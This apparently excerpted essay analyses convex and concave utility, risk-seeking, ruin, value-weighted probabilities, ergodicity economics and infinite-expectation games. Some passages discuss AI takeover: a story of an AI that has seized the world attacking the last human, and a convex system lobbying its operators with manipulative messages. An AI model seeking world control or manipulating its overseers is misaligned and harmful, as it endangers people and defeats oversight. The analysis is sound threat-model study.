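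The evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. Kunreuther and Wright studied farmers in Bangladesh who chose between growing rice to eat and jute to sell. Jute was riskier but often paid better on average. Large farms planted proportionally more jute than medium-sized ones, as the model predicts, but so did the smallest farms. The small farmers may have been gambling to escape poverty, though an observational study cannot rule out other reasons.

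De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle tested the prediction about variation more directly by following 232 French and 240 British adults for a year. The most extreme risk-takers and risk-avoiders both had fewer resources than the people in between, and poorer people's choices varied more. However, the gambles were hypothetical, with payoffs of up to 800 euros. Du Buisson de Courson and his co-authors also warn that their search for evidence was informal and probably favoured studies that fit the model.

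### Staking a share on a chance of everything

The curves described so far are convex only in places. Now suppose that utility is convex all the way up to the known total. Take a share-based agent with f(s) = s², and offer it an even chance of controlling everything or nothing in exchange for its current share. Keeping the share has utility s², and the gamble has expected utility 1/2. The agent accepts whenever

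s² < 1/2, or s < 0.71 approximately

If the world holds 1,000,000 units, the agent will stake 700,000 of them on a coin toss for all 1,000,000, although it loses 200,000 units on average. More generally, an agent with a share s of the total will stake it for any chance greater than s² of getting everything. The table shows the lowest acceptable chance for four versions of f.

| Utility of a share | To give up half of everything | To give up 90% of everything |
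|---|---|---|
| √s (concave) | 71% | 95% |
| s (linear) | 50% | 90% |
| s² (convex) | 25% | 81% |
| s¹⁰ (strongly convex) | 0.1% | 35% |

Even the last of these agents becomes more careful as its share approaches 1, but an agent whose utility doubles with each extra unit may not. Suppose its utility is u = 2^r − 1, where r is the number of units it holds, so that holding nothing has a utility of zero. If it already holds many units and is offered a gamble that adds k more with probability p and otherwise takes everything, it accepts whenever p is greater than about 1/2^k. For 10 extra units, a chance of 1 in 1,000 is enough. The amount it already holds makes almost no difference, so it would risk a million units for those 10 as readily as it would risk a hundred.

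*All About Concave and Convex Agents* illustrates this with a short story. An AI system of this kind has taken over the world except for one townhouse, where the last human lives. The human has a bomb that would destroy the accessible universe and has wired it to burglar alarms. The townhouse is less than a trillionth of the world, and the system's best plan for seizing it has a one in eighty billion chance of success. But the extra memory it could fit there would multiply its reward enormously, so the system attacks, and the bomb goes off.

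Such an agent would accept far worse odds than those in the story. Thirty-seven more doublings would multiply its utility by about 137 billion, enough to justify a 1 in 80 billion chance of success. But the story requires exponential utility. An agent with utility r² that already held all but a trillionth of the world would attack only if the chance of failure were below about two in a trillion.

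### What fair gambles do to convex utility

The agent in the townhouse story can only choose between a terrible gamble and no gamble. Suppose instead that an agent with r units of resources can take any fair gamble in which no outcome exceeds a known total R. That is, it can choose any lottery over amounts from 0 to R whose average is r. Let V(r) be the expected utility of the best such lottery.

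The agent can reach any point on the straight line between two points on the utility curve by gambling between the corresponding amounts, so V(r) looks like a string stretched tightly over the curve. V is the concave envelope of u, the lowest concave curve that never goes below u.

The proof takes two steps. First, V is concave, because an agent can gamble between two amounts and then take the best lottery available from whichever amount it receives. Second, V cannot lie above any concave curve g that is at least as high as u everywhere. For any lottery with an average of r, the expected value of u is at most the expected value of g, which is at most g(r) because g is concave.

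If u is convex all the way from 0 to R, the string touches the curve only at its two ends:

V(r) = u(0) + (r/R) · [u(R) − u(0)]

The agent's best gamble is to stake everything it has for an r/R chance of winning all the world's resources. Each unit adds 1/R to its chance of controlling everything, so the agent values resources linearly. For example, let u = r² and R = 100. If the agent had to keep what it holds, its first 10 units would give it a utility of 100 and its next 10 would add 300. With fair gambles, each group of 10 adds 1,000, because it adds ten percentage points to the chance of holding all 100 units, which would give a utility of 10,000.

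The degree of convexity then no longer affects how many resources an agent chooses to bring to the final gamble. An agent with utility r² and one whose utility doubles with every unit are both risk-neutral about that amount. Both refuse some gambles that they would have accepted if no better gamble were available. The agent with f(s) = s², for example, would no longer swap a 70% share for a 50% chance of everything, because a fair gamble would give it a 70% chance of everything.

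The townhouse system would not attack either. It holds nearly the whole world, so a fair gamble for the rest would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, and the story depends on nobody offering it that gamble.

If only part of the curve is convex, the string replaces only part of it. Suppose a family's utility is 0 below 100 units and 1 at 100 or more. The string rises in a straight line to 100 and is flat afterwards, so a family with 60 units can gamble for a 60% chance of meeting its needs. On Friedman and Savage's curve, the string touches the two concave stretches and passes over the convex stretch between them. Anyone with wealth between the two points of contact would gamble until they reached one of them, which would leave few people with middling wealth. Markowitz's curve avoids this prediction because it moves as people get used to a new level of wealth.

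The agent is less inclined to gamble when the odds are worse. Suppose a casino keeps 10% of stakes on average, so that an agent who stakes its whole share s has only a 0.9s chance of winning everything. If f(s) = s², the agent gambles when 0.9s is greater than s², that is, when its share is below 90%. The result also depends on someone being willing to take the other side of the gamble, and on the agent knowing the total.

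### Why repeated gambling ends in ruin

Fair gambles do not change an agent's average resources. Suppose an agent starts with r units and keeps taking fair gambles until it has either nothing or the total, R. If P is the probability that it ends up with R, its average final holding is P · R. This must equal r, so P = r/R, however the agent divides up its bets. An agent that starts with 1 unit in a world of 1,000,000 ends up with nothing 999,999 times in 1,000,000. If no finite amount would make it stop, its chance of avoiding ruin tends to zero.

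Unfair odds make large gains even less likely. An agent that starts with 1 unit must double its holdings twenty times in a row to reach a million. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.45, its chance of doing so is about one in nine million.

An agent that repeatedly stakes everything may be ruined even when the odds are favourable. With a 60% chance of winning each time, its average holdings grow by 20% per gamble, but it has only one chance in 27,000 of winning all twenty. An agent with linear utility would accept the same gambles, so ruin does not require convex utility. An agent with logarithmic utility would never stake everything, because the logarithm tends to minus infinity as resources approach zero.

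A high probability of ruin does not by itself show that gambling was a mistake. The economist Paul Samuelson argues in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) that judging a gamble requires considering the utility of each outcome as well as the probability of a gain. To an agent with utility r², a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,000 units is worth a million times as much as 1 unit for certain.

*A Problem in Making Resources Last* considers someone who uses up a resource at a constant rate and can sometimes take a fair gamble with it. The resource eventually runs out whether or not they gamble. Fair gambles can't postpone that date on average, but they can change how widely the possible dates are spread. This person would want a wide spread if they value each extra year more than the last, and a narrow one if they value each extra year less.

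### Would powerful convex agents be rare?

A commenter on *All About Concave and Convex Agents* argues that we will almost never have to bargain with a powerful convex agent, because nearly all of them will have destroyed themselves by taking insane risks. The calculation above supports the premise if such agents keep finding gambles to take, but the premise alone is not enough to establish the conclusion.

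Suppose 1,000 convex agents each control a thousandth of the world's resources and make fair bets with one another until one has everything. The other 999 have nothing, but convex agents still control all the world's resources. For someone worried about how many resources convex agents will control, a one-in-a-thousand chance that a given agent takes everything is therefore as bad on average as the certainty that it keeps its thousandth.

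The inference is stronger when losing destroys the stakes, as the bomb does in the townhouse story, or when the resources go to agents of another kind. If each of the 1,000 agents attempts something with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and failure destroys only that agent and its resources, probably none will survive.

An agent that expects access to fair gambles later loses nothing by waiting to gamble, and it values resources linearly until then. Another commenter imagines convex agents trading normally and gathering resources to prepare for a "final trade", in which the loser of a coin toss gives everything to the winner. Many powerful convex agents could exist before that happens.

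The essay also questions whether opportunities to gamble everything are so common. Surviving usually helps an agent gain resources, and a system with many copies of itself would find it hard to risk its whole existence. But the essay gives a reason for a convex system to take risks while it is still weak: the expansion of the universe carries more stars out of reach every day, so the system would want to start spreading as soon as possible. It might send its operators feverish messages to win them over, even if 99% of such attempts only alarmed them. This partly supports the inference, since a system that behaved like this would probably fail before it became powerful.

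An agent that controls all of a known total has no reason to keep gambling, because a gamble can only reduce its share. With f(s) = s², an agent that controls 99% of the total would stake it all only for a better than 98% chance of controlling everything. Another commenter expects convex agents to maximise their chance of reaching this position and then stop gambling. The few that succeed by luck would therefore not go on to ruin themselves. The essay's author concludes that the argument that convex agents ruin themselves is too narrow to justify giving up on preparing for them.

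## How uncertainty about the size of the world shifts weight to the largest worlds

When an agent knows the size of its world, the factor R^γ multiplies every possible utility by the same number, so it doesn't affect the agent's decisions. If the agent is uncertain about the size, the factor varies across the worlds it might be in. An agent with a positive size exponent then gives a large world more weight than the world's probability, even if the agent dislikes risk.

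### Value-weighted probability

Suppose the agent assigns a probability p(R) to each possible size, and nothing it does can change these probabilities. It chooses between options that may give it different shares in different worlds. If F(R) is the expected value of f(s) that an option gives in a world of size R, the option's expected utility is

EU = p(R₁)·R₁^γ·F(R₁) + p(R₂)·R₂^γ·F(R₂) + …

Let Z = p(R₁)·R₁^γ + p(R₂)·R₂^γ + …, the sum of the factors in front of the F's. Dividing each factor by Z gives a set of weights that sum to 1:

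p*(R) = p(R)·R^γ / Z

The expected utility is then

EU = Z · [p*(R₁)·F(R₁) + p*(R₂)·F(R₂) + …]

Z is positive and the same for every option, so it cannot affect which option is best. The agent therefore chooses exactly as if the probability of each size R were p*(R), the value-weighted probability, and it cared only about f(s).

These weights combine how likely each world is with how much the agent thinks is at stake there. They aren't the agent's beliefs, so if someone asked how likely a large world is, it would still answer with p(R).

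In the world that holds 1 unit with probability 0.99 and 1,000,000 units with probability 0.01, the weights are as follows.

| Size exponent | p·R^γ, small world | p·R^γ, large world | Weight of the large world |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1% |
| γ = 1/2 | 0.99 | 10 | 91% |
| γ = 1 | 0.99 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

The two worlds count equally when 1,000,000^γ is 99, which happens at γ ≈ 0.33.

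Now suppose f is concave, equal to the square root of the agent's share, and the agent must choose between two plans. Plan A gives it 81% of the world if the world is small and 1% if it is large. Plan B gives it 1% if the world is small and 81% if it is large. With γ = 0, plan A is worth 0.89 and plan B 0.11, so the agent picks A. With γ = 1/2, the value-weighted averages of f are 0.17 for A and 0.83 for B, and with γ = 1 they are about 0.10 and 0.90, so it picks B in both cases.

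At every value of γ, the agent would choose a certain half of whatever world it is in over a coin toss between everything and nothing, because the certain half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, and the coin toss is worth 0.5. An observer who recorded only shares might well call the agent risk-seeking, because Plan B leaves it with a hundredth of its world 99 times out of 100. The coin toss is a better test of its attitude to risk because the odds are the same in both worlds.

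With γ = 1/2, the agent's utility is √r, so it is risk-averse. It holds about 101 units on average under plan A and about 8,100 under plan B, and even a risk-averse agent can accept a gamble that raises its average holdings eightyfold.

With logarithmic utility, the size of the world adds the same amount to the utility of every option instead of multiplying it, because ln r = ln R + ln(r/R). An agent with this utility therefore gives the large world a weight equal to its probability, 1%, while an agent with utility √r gives it 91%.

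If the agent will get the same share of the large world whatever it does, its decision depends entirely on what happens in the small world, even if the large world carries 99.99% of the weight.

### A power-law tail

A world with only two possible sizes is artificial. Suppose instead that available resources follow a power law:

P(R > x) = x^(−α), for x of 1 or more

The smaller α is, the heavier the tail, meaning that very large worlds are more likely. The probability density at x is α·x^(−α−1). Multiplying it by x^γ and integrating from x upwards gives α/(α−γ) · x^(γ−α), and integrating over all sizes gives α/(α−γ). The ratio of the two is the weight of all worlds larger than x:

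P*(R > x) = x^(γ−α)

This requires γ to be below α, since otherwise Z is infinite and the weights are undefined.

The weights also follow a power law, with the smaller exponent α − γ. If α = 1.5, worlds above 10,000 units have a probability of one in a million. An agent with γ = 1 gives them a weight of 10,000^(−0.5), or 1%, which is ten thousand times their probability. With γ = 1/2 the weight is 0.01%, and with γ = 1.4 it is 40%.

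This effect is much milder than in the two-size example. With γ = 1, half the weight still falls on worlds smaller than 4 units and 90% on worlds smaller than 100. The two-size example is more extreme because it puts 1% of the probability at a million units, a size that this power law has only a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding.

The weights depend heavily on the shape of the tail. If α were 1.1, worlds above 10,000 units would have a probability of about one in 25,000, and an agent with γ = 1 would give them 40% of the weight instead of 1%. With a tail that falls exponentially, P(R > x) = e^(−x), the effect nearly vanishes, because worlds above 13.8 units have a probability of one in a million and a weight of about 15 in a million.

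### When size comes from compound growth

A world can also become very large through a long run of ordinary good luck. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of resources, and in each period its resources either triple or halve with equal probability. If they triple in k of T periods, it ends with 3^k / 2^(T−k) units.

Good and bad periods are equally likely, but a good one multiplies R^γ by 3^γ and a bad one multiplies it by 2^(−γ). In the value-weighted probabilities, each period is therefore good with a chance of

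3^γ / (3^γ + 2^(−γ)) = 6^γ / (6^γ + 1)

In the histories that an agent with linear utility (γ = 1) weights most heavily, 6/7 of periods, or about 86%, are good. For an agent with utility √r (γ = 1/2), the share is about 71%. An agent with logarithmic utility keeps the ordinary probabilities, so it gives the most weight to the typical history, in which 50% of periods are good.

Over 100 periods, the expected size of the world is 1.75^100, or about 2 × 10²⁴ units. The table shows how much of that comes from histories with different numbers of good periods.

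| Good periods out of 100 | Size reached | Probability | Part of the expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.4 × 10⁸ | 8% | under 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 71 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.007% |
| 86 | 6.6 × 10³⁶ | 1 in 29 trillion | 11% |
| 100 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 in 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 0.00002% |

Histories with 50 good periods contribute almost nothing to a linear agent's expected utility because the world stays small. The history with 100 good periods produces the largest world but also contributes almost nothing, because it is so unlikely. The histories that contribute most are in between, where another good period would reduce the probability by about the same factor as it would increase the size.

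The histories that provide most of the expected size become less likely as growth continues. Over 10 periods, there is a 5.5% chance that at least 8 are good, and such histories provide 84% of the expected size. Over 100 periods, the chance that at least 80 are good is about one in 1.8 billion, yet such histories provide more than 95% of the expected size.

### Choosing how to grow

In these examples the agent had no influence over growth. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2026) studies a decision-maker who can influence it. The decision-maker starts with one unit of wealth and chooses a single action for all periods, such as keeping 70% of wealth in shares and 30% in bonds. In each period, the economy is in one of a finite number of states, and the action and the state together determine the number by which wealth is multiplied. The decision-maker cares only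 about the utility of final wealth. Wealth is the main application, but the mathematics also fits a government choosing a growth policy, or a population that may grow or die out.

Final wealth depends on how often each state occurs, not on the order. Let h be the fraction of periods that are good (or, with more than two states, the list of fractions), and let g(a, h) be the average logarithmic growth rate of wealth under action a. Over a long horizon T, the probability that the fraction is near h is roughly e^(−I(h)·T), where I(h) measures how rare h is. I(h) is zero for the typical fraction and larger for fractions further from it.

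Take a utility function with constant relative risk aversion ρ. If ρ is below 1, utility grows in proportion to e^((1−ρ)·g·T), so histories with fraction h contribute about e^([(1−ρ)·g − I]·T) to expected utility. When T is large, the fraction with the biggest exponent overwhelms all the others. Eden and colleagues convert this exponent back into a steady growth rate that the decision-maker would consider as good as the action:

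C(a) = max over h of [ g(a, h) − I(h)/(1−ρ) ], if 0 ≤ ρ < 1

C(a) = min over h of [ g(a, h) + I(h)/(ρ−1) ], if ρ > 1

In the world whose resources triple or halve each period, with ρ = 0, the typical fraction of good periods is h = 1/2, where g is 0.203 and I is 0, so g − I is 0.203. If every period is good, g − I is 0.405. It is largest at h = 6/7, where g is 0.843 and I is 0.283. Its value there, 0.560, is the logarithm of 1.75, the average factor by which resources grow in each period.

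With ρ above 1, utility has a ceiling but falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so unusually bad histories dominate expected utility. A decision-maker with ρ = 2, whose utility is −1/r, acts as if only 14% of periods would be good. They value the process no more than a certain loss of 14% per period, even though it typically grows by 22% per period. The typical history determines the value of the process only when utility is logarithmic (ρ = 1).

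Eden and colleagues prove that as the horizon gets longer, the best action approaches the one that maximises C(a). Choosing an action, unlike choosing a share in a world of given size, can change which history dominates, so the decision-maker has to find the dominant history for each action separately.

Suppose someone offers a decision-maker a perfect forecast of how often each state will occur, in exchange for a fixed fraction of her wealth in every period. The paper concludes that if her relative risk aversion is constant and the horizon is long enough, she should refuse, however small the fraction. Her expected utility comes almost entirely from one rare frequency of states, and she has already chosen the best action for it. The forecast would help her only at other frequencies, which add little to her expected utility. She might still pay a one-off fee, because it would not reduce her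 growth rate.

### Hope and fear in the same decision

With constant relative risk aversion, either extraordinary wealth or ruin drives a decision-maker's choices, but not both. Eden and colleagues also consider "two-tailed" utility functions, which are unbounded above and below. These behave like a function with relative risk aversion 0 ≤ ρ⁺ < 1 at high wealth and like one with ρ⁻ > 1 at low wealth. Their shape at intermediate wealth makes no difference in the long run.

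Let C⁺(a) and C⁻(a) be the growth rates that the two formulas give for action a, with ρ⁺ in the first and ρ⁻ in the second. Expected utility is then approximately

e^((1−ρ⁺)·C⁺·T) − e^(−(ρ⁻−1)·C⁻·T)

The positive term comes from histories of extraordinary growth and the negative term from histories of ruin. Whichever grows faster eventually swamps the other. The best policy is to make C⁺(a) as large as possible, subject to

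(1−ρ⁺)·C⁺(a) + (ρ⁻−1)·C⁻(a) ≥ 0

so that ruin does not take over. If no action satisfies this condition, the decision-maker should choose the one with the highest C⁻(a).

For example, suppose an investor with wealth r has utility r − 1/r. She divides her money between cash, which loses 3% per period, and a stock, which gains 10% with probability 0.95 and loses 80% with probability 0.05. If she holds only the stock, her average wealth grows by 5.5% per period, but the average of 1/r grows by about 11%, so the risk of ruin eventually dominates her expected utility. With 87% in the stock, both averages grow by about 4.4%. She should choose this share because it is the largest she can hold without the risk of ruin dominating.

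A fund that held only the stock would almost certainly grow over a long period. This investor keeps some cash because of the rare histories in which it would not. An analyst who saw only cases where wealth grew would conclude that she was risk-neutral and would be puzzled that she kept any cash.

She can do better by splitting her money into two funds at the start and never moving any between them. One holds only the stock, and the other holds the mix that best protects her against ruin. The stock fund makes her rich if she is lucky, and the cautious fund limits the damage if she is not. Over a long horizon, her money grows at the same rate as it would with perfect foresight, so information is again not worth a permanent cut in growth.

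### What the growth results depend on

These results do not require a heavy tail, since wealth can change only by a limited factor in each period and the extreme outcomes come from compounding. But they do require that the chance of an unusual fraction of good periods shrink exponentially as the horizon grows, at a rate given by a convex function I. This condition holds for independent periods and for many processes in which the influence of the past fades. When periods are independent and relative risk aversion is constant, the formulas for C(a) are exact at every horizon.

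Good and bad periods often come in runs, which makes unusual histories less rare. In the extreme case, one draw at the start fixes the growth rate forever. Histories with the highest possible rate then dominate the average, instead of those with 86% good periods, because faster-growing histories no longer become rarer over time. Martin Weitzman used the same reasoning to argue that people should discount the distant future at the lowest possible rate.

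A limit on utility also does not always make an agent act on the frequencies of a typical history. Eden and colleagues mention an investor with relative risk aversion above 1 whose wealth is certain to grow. Her utility has a ceiling, and adding a floor far below her current wealth would not affect her, yet she still acts on unusually pessimistic frequencies.

Eden and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should decide this way. They are open to the view that very long horizons stretch expected utility theory "beyond plausibility". They also point to a practical problem. Nobody will ever observe the rare histories that drive the decision, so the probabilities of those histories can only come from a model of how the states arise.

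### Growth-optimal choice

Some economists and physicists say the agent should ignore the rare histories and look at what almost certainly happens over time. In 1956, John Kelly worked out how a gambler can make wealth grow as fast as possible in the long run. In a double-or-nothing game with probability p of winning, the gambler should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth each time, as *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* explains. With a 60% chance of winning, the gambler stakes 20%, and wealth typically grows by about 2% per round. Staking everything every time would almost certainly end in ruin.

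Kelly's rule maximises expected logarithmic utility, but Kelly did not present it as a claim about utility. According to *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he considered utility "too general" to help with his problems.

Peters and Adamou (2026) go further in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* and argue that growth over time should guide choice in general. Their standard example is a coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% per round, but a typical gambler loses about 5% per round because one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, average wealth is 131 times the starting amount, while the typical gambler has half a percent of the starting amount left and only about 14% of gamblers are ahead. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, attribute the growth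 in the average to a few untypical histories.

Peters and Adamou object that each gambler lives through a single history and never experiences an average over possible worlds. They therefore recommend the option that leaves the gambler ahead with a probability that approaches 1 over time. This means maximising expected wealth if gains and losses change wealth by fixed amounts, and maximising the expected logarithm of wealth if they multiply it.

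They connect this rule to expected utility theory through a function v of wealth that they call the ergodicity transformation. They call a quantity ergodic if its average over time equals its expected value. An agent that maximises the expected value of u chooses growth-optimally if v has a long-run growth rate, that rate is ergodic, and u equals v up to scale and an added constant. Their examples include √r, which fits wealth whose fluctuations grow with the square root of its size.

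Convex utility can also be growth-optimal. Peters and Adamou construct a process with exponential utility in which fluctuations shrink as wealth grows. A poor agent in this process has good reason to take risks, because wealth is hard to lose once it is large. On their account, an apparent taste for risk may be a sensible response to circumstances.

### The expected-utility reply

*Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) answers that expected utility theory compares probability distributions and never assumed that anyone experiences an average. The theory applies to a choice that one person makes once. Every decision under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that will never happen, and this doesn't require parallel universes.

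They also give a case in which the growth rate is a poor guide. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 in every round, leaving them with a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies their wealth by 10 in each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it divides it by 10^200,000 instead. Almost everyone would choose B, which leads to $10 million with a probability above 99.9%, even though the tiny chance of disaster makes its expected logarithmic growth far lower than A's.

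This is a good objection to judging every multiplicative gamble by its growth rate, however short the gamble is, but it doesn't refute Peters and Adamou's claim about long periods. Over 7,000 rounds, the disaster would have about an even chance of happening, and a single disaster would leave B far behind A. The example counts equally against logarithmic utility, since someone maximising expected logarithmic utility would also choose A.

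Paul Samuelson's objection to maximising growth applies at any horizon. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing* (1971), he denied that maximising growth generally maximises the expected utility of final wealth, even approximately. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011), he accepted that a growth-maximiser will end up richer than him with odds that approach certainty, but wrote that he would still follow his own tastes for risk. According to Ross (1999), Samuelson thought this near-certainty was too weak a reason to call every other choice irrational.

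Samuelson's point seems right if the agent's utility function describes what it cares about. An agent with linear utility would take the coin gamble for 100 rounds even though it would probably lose nearly everything. Someone who finds this unacceptable has reason to doubt that their own utility is linear, but doesn't need to give up expected utility.

The two sides also disagree about evidence. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that the approach has produced few testable implications. Peters and Adamou reply that it makes at least one prediction, that people's apparent utility functions should change with the way their wealth grows. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found such a change. Their participants chose roughly as if they had linear utility when gambles added to or subtracted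 from their wealth, and roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied it.

Doctor and colleagues criticised an early version of this experiment. Participants made 312 choices in each condition, but the experimenters played out only ten of them, at the end, so nobody received the intermediate amounts that the analysis treated as payoffs. Multiplied gains are also harder to estimate, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. The experiment is some evidence that circumstances affect caution, but it can't establish that people are maximising growth or that they should.

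Peters and Gell-Mann accept that an average can matter to a member of a large group that shares its resources. For a world whose resources triple or halve each period, the group would have to be enormous. Even if a million independent worlds pooled their resources after 100 periods, the chance that any of them had at least 80 good periods would be only about 1 in 1,800. Without such a world, the pool would almost certainly fall far short of the average.

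When the size of the world is fixed permanently, there is nothing to average over time. An agent that faces a 1% chance of a million units ends up in one of the two worlds and stays there. Peters and Gell-Mann say their methods offer little insight into gambles that happen only once and have no further consequences. The growth rule gives the agent no reason to replace the value-weighted probabilities under that kind of uncertainty.

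## Expected values that do not settle, and bounded utility

When the chance of a world larger than x is x^(−α), the average of R^γ is infinite once the size exponent γ reaches α. Value-weighted probabilities then do not exist, and the agent can no longer rank its options by expected utility.

The table shows how the average builds up when α = 1. Each entry counts only worlds up to the cutoff.

| Largest world counted | γ = 1/2 | γ = 1 | γ = 3/2 |
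|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 1.8 | 4.6 | 18 |
| 10,000 units | 1.98 | 9.2 | 198 |
| 1,000,000 units | 1.998 | 13.8 | 1,998 |
| No cutoff | 2 | infinite | infinite |

With γ = 1, each tenfold increase in the cutoff adds another 2.3 to the sum, so the sum grows without limit. The weights also keep shifting toward larger worlds as the cutoff rises. Half the weight falls on worlds above 1,000 units if the agent ignores worlds above a million, and on worlds above 10^50 units if it ignores worlds above 10^100.

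Without a cutoff, the agent can't make even easy choices. Suppose it can have either 1% or 99% of whatever world it is in. The larger share is better in every possible world, but both options have infinite expected utility, so comparing their expected utilities doesn't rank one above the other.

### The St Petersburg game

Nicolas Bernoulli, a cousin of the Bernoulli who proposed averaging utilities, described the best-known case of this kind in a letter of 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2^n units if the first heads comes on flip n. The average payout is

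(1/2)·2 + (1/4)·4 + (1/8)·8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. If the payout is the size of the world, the chance of a world of at least 2^n units is 2/2^n, so these sizes also follow a power law with α = 1.

A player with utility √r has a finite expected utility of about 2.4, and would sell the ticket for about 6 units. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, expected utility becomes infinite again if the payoffs are set in utility. Suppose the ticket pays whatever amount has a utility of 2^n when the first heads comes on flip n. For this player, that amount is 4^n units. Such an amount exists for every n if utility has no ceiling, however slowly it grows.

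The Petrograd game adds one unit to every payout of the St. Petersburg game. Its outcome is better however the coin lands, yet its expected utility is also infinite.

An agent that values the St Petersburg game above every finite prize will regret any prize it wins. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* uses this to construct a money pump, a series of offers that makes an agent pay for something it could have had for free. The agent starts with a ticket to a slightly improved version of the game. Once it learns what it has won, it will pay $100 to swap the prize for a ticket to the ordinary game. It can foresee this, so it pays $50 beforehand to commit itself to keeping the prize, which it could have kept for free by declining both offers.

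Kosonen also shows that two copies of a better game can be worth no more than two copies of a worse one. Suppose the St Petersburg game gives 2^n happy lives if a coin first lands heads on flip n, and the worse game gives one life fewer in every case. If two planets play the better game with the same dime, each gets 2^n lives, for a total of 2·2^n. For the worse game, they use the same dime, but a penny decides which planet gets one life, and the other gets 2·2^n − 1. Each planet then has the odds of the worse game, but the total is still 2·2^n however the coins land.

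### When gains and losses are both unlimited

An infinite expected value at least shows that a gamble is better than any fixed prize. If the possible losses are unlimited too, there may be no expected value at all. In the Pasadena game, invented by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek, the player gains 2^n/n if the first heads comes on an odd flip n and loses 2^n/n if it comes on an even one. Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives

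1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order, the sum is about 0.69. Repeatedly adding one gain and then two losses gives about 0.35, and other orders can give any total. The outcomes of a gamble have no correct order, so the game has no expected value.

The Altadena game pays a dollar more than the Pasadena game in every case, so it should be better. Mark Colyvan's extension of expected utility theory gives this result. It takes the difference between two gambles' payoffs in each state of the world, which here is always a dollar, and averages those differences. But it can't compare the Pasadena game with getting nothing for sure, because the differences are then the Pasadena game's own payoffs, which have no settled average.

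### Wilkinson on the value of the future

Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that on some moral views this problem arises in every real choice. On these views, a life matters equally whenever and wherever someone lives it, outcomes are better when they have more total value, and options are better when they have more expected value.

One argument is that somebody might someday play a Pasadena game for moral stakes, and any nonzero chance of this would leave the expected value of the whole future undefined. Wilkinson does not rely on this argument, because we may know that nobody ever will play such a game. Moreover, someone who refuses to rule out any possible outcome can still rule out some probability distributions over outcomes.

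Wilkinson finds a second argument more compelling. It concerns the time after some distant date, perhaps a thousand or a billion years ahead, beyond which we can predict only that physical trends will continue. By then, life may have spread to many clusters that the expansion of the universe has moved out of one another's reach, so a disaster in one cannot harm the rest. In his model, each cluster has some chance of dying out in a given period and at least as large a chance of founding another. Total value is proportional to the sum of the years each cluster exists.

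Suppose the two chances are equal and there is one cluster at the start. The expected number of clusters is then one in every future year, so the expected total over all years is infinite, even though every cluster will almost certainly die out eventually. The chance of more than x cluster-years falls roughly in proportion to 1/√x, a tail with α = 1/2.

Clusters might also contain more misery than happiness. In the simplest version of the model, the average cluster-year is equally likely to be good or bad. The expected gains and losses are then both infinite, so the expected value is undefined. Wilkinson calls this distribution the Aquila game. Someone who relies on expected value alone can't say that saving a child is better than doing nothing, or even that two breakfast cereals with identical prospects are equally good.

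Wilkinson considers the objection that growth can't continue forever. He replies that we don't know this, and that the Aquila game assigns zero probability to an infinite total anyway. Another objection is that some physical phenomenon could destroy every cluster at once, but there is a chance that no such phenomenon is possible, and this chance is enough to leave the expected value undefined. If good clusters are more likely than bad ones, the distribution becomes lopsided, but its expected value is still undefined.

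The result depends heavily on births keeping up with deaths. If each cluster had a 1% chance of dying out each year and a 0.9% chance of founding another, the expected total would be only 1,000 cluster-years. Wilkinson needs only a small probability that births keep up indefinitely, but someone who claims to know that life can reach only finite resources could deny even that small probability. This objection would resemble the reply he allows against the Pasadena argument.

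A curved utility function can restore a finite expectation without being bounded. Wilkinson's earlier working paper, *The unexpected value of the future* (2022), uses the fourth root of value for gains and its mirror image for losses. The exponent has to be below 1/2, so a square root would not be enough. But Wilkinson doubts that we should choose an attitude to risk based on the gambles we happen to face.

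He prefers to keep risk-neutrality and extend expected value theory. His rule lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best, averages the differences between them while leaving out the same small fraction at each end, and takes the limit as that fraction shrinks towards zero. If saving a child adds the same amount of value to every outcome, the rule counts saving the child as an improvement of exactly that amount.

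### Impossibility results for unbounded utility

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, has proved that some of these problems do not depend on expected utility theory. His first result concerns any way of ranking lotteries, and shows that three conditions cannot all hold:

- No two lotteries are each better than the other.
- There is an endless sequence of outcomes A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, starting above some baseline A₀, in which each is more than twice as good as the last. More precisely, a coin toss between A₀ and the next outcome is always better than the present outcome for certain.
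- Replacing every prize in a lottery with something better makes the lottery better, even if there are infinitely many prizes. Christiano calls this dominance.

For the proof, take a lottery that gives A₀ with probability 1/2, A₁ with probability 1/4, A₂ with probability 1/8, and so on. Replace A₀ with a coin toss between A₀ and A₁, A₁ with a coin toss between A₀ and A₂, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new lottery is better than the old one. But the new lottery still gives A₀ with probability 1/2, A₁ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, A₂ with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on, so it is the same lottery and would have to be better than itself.

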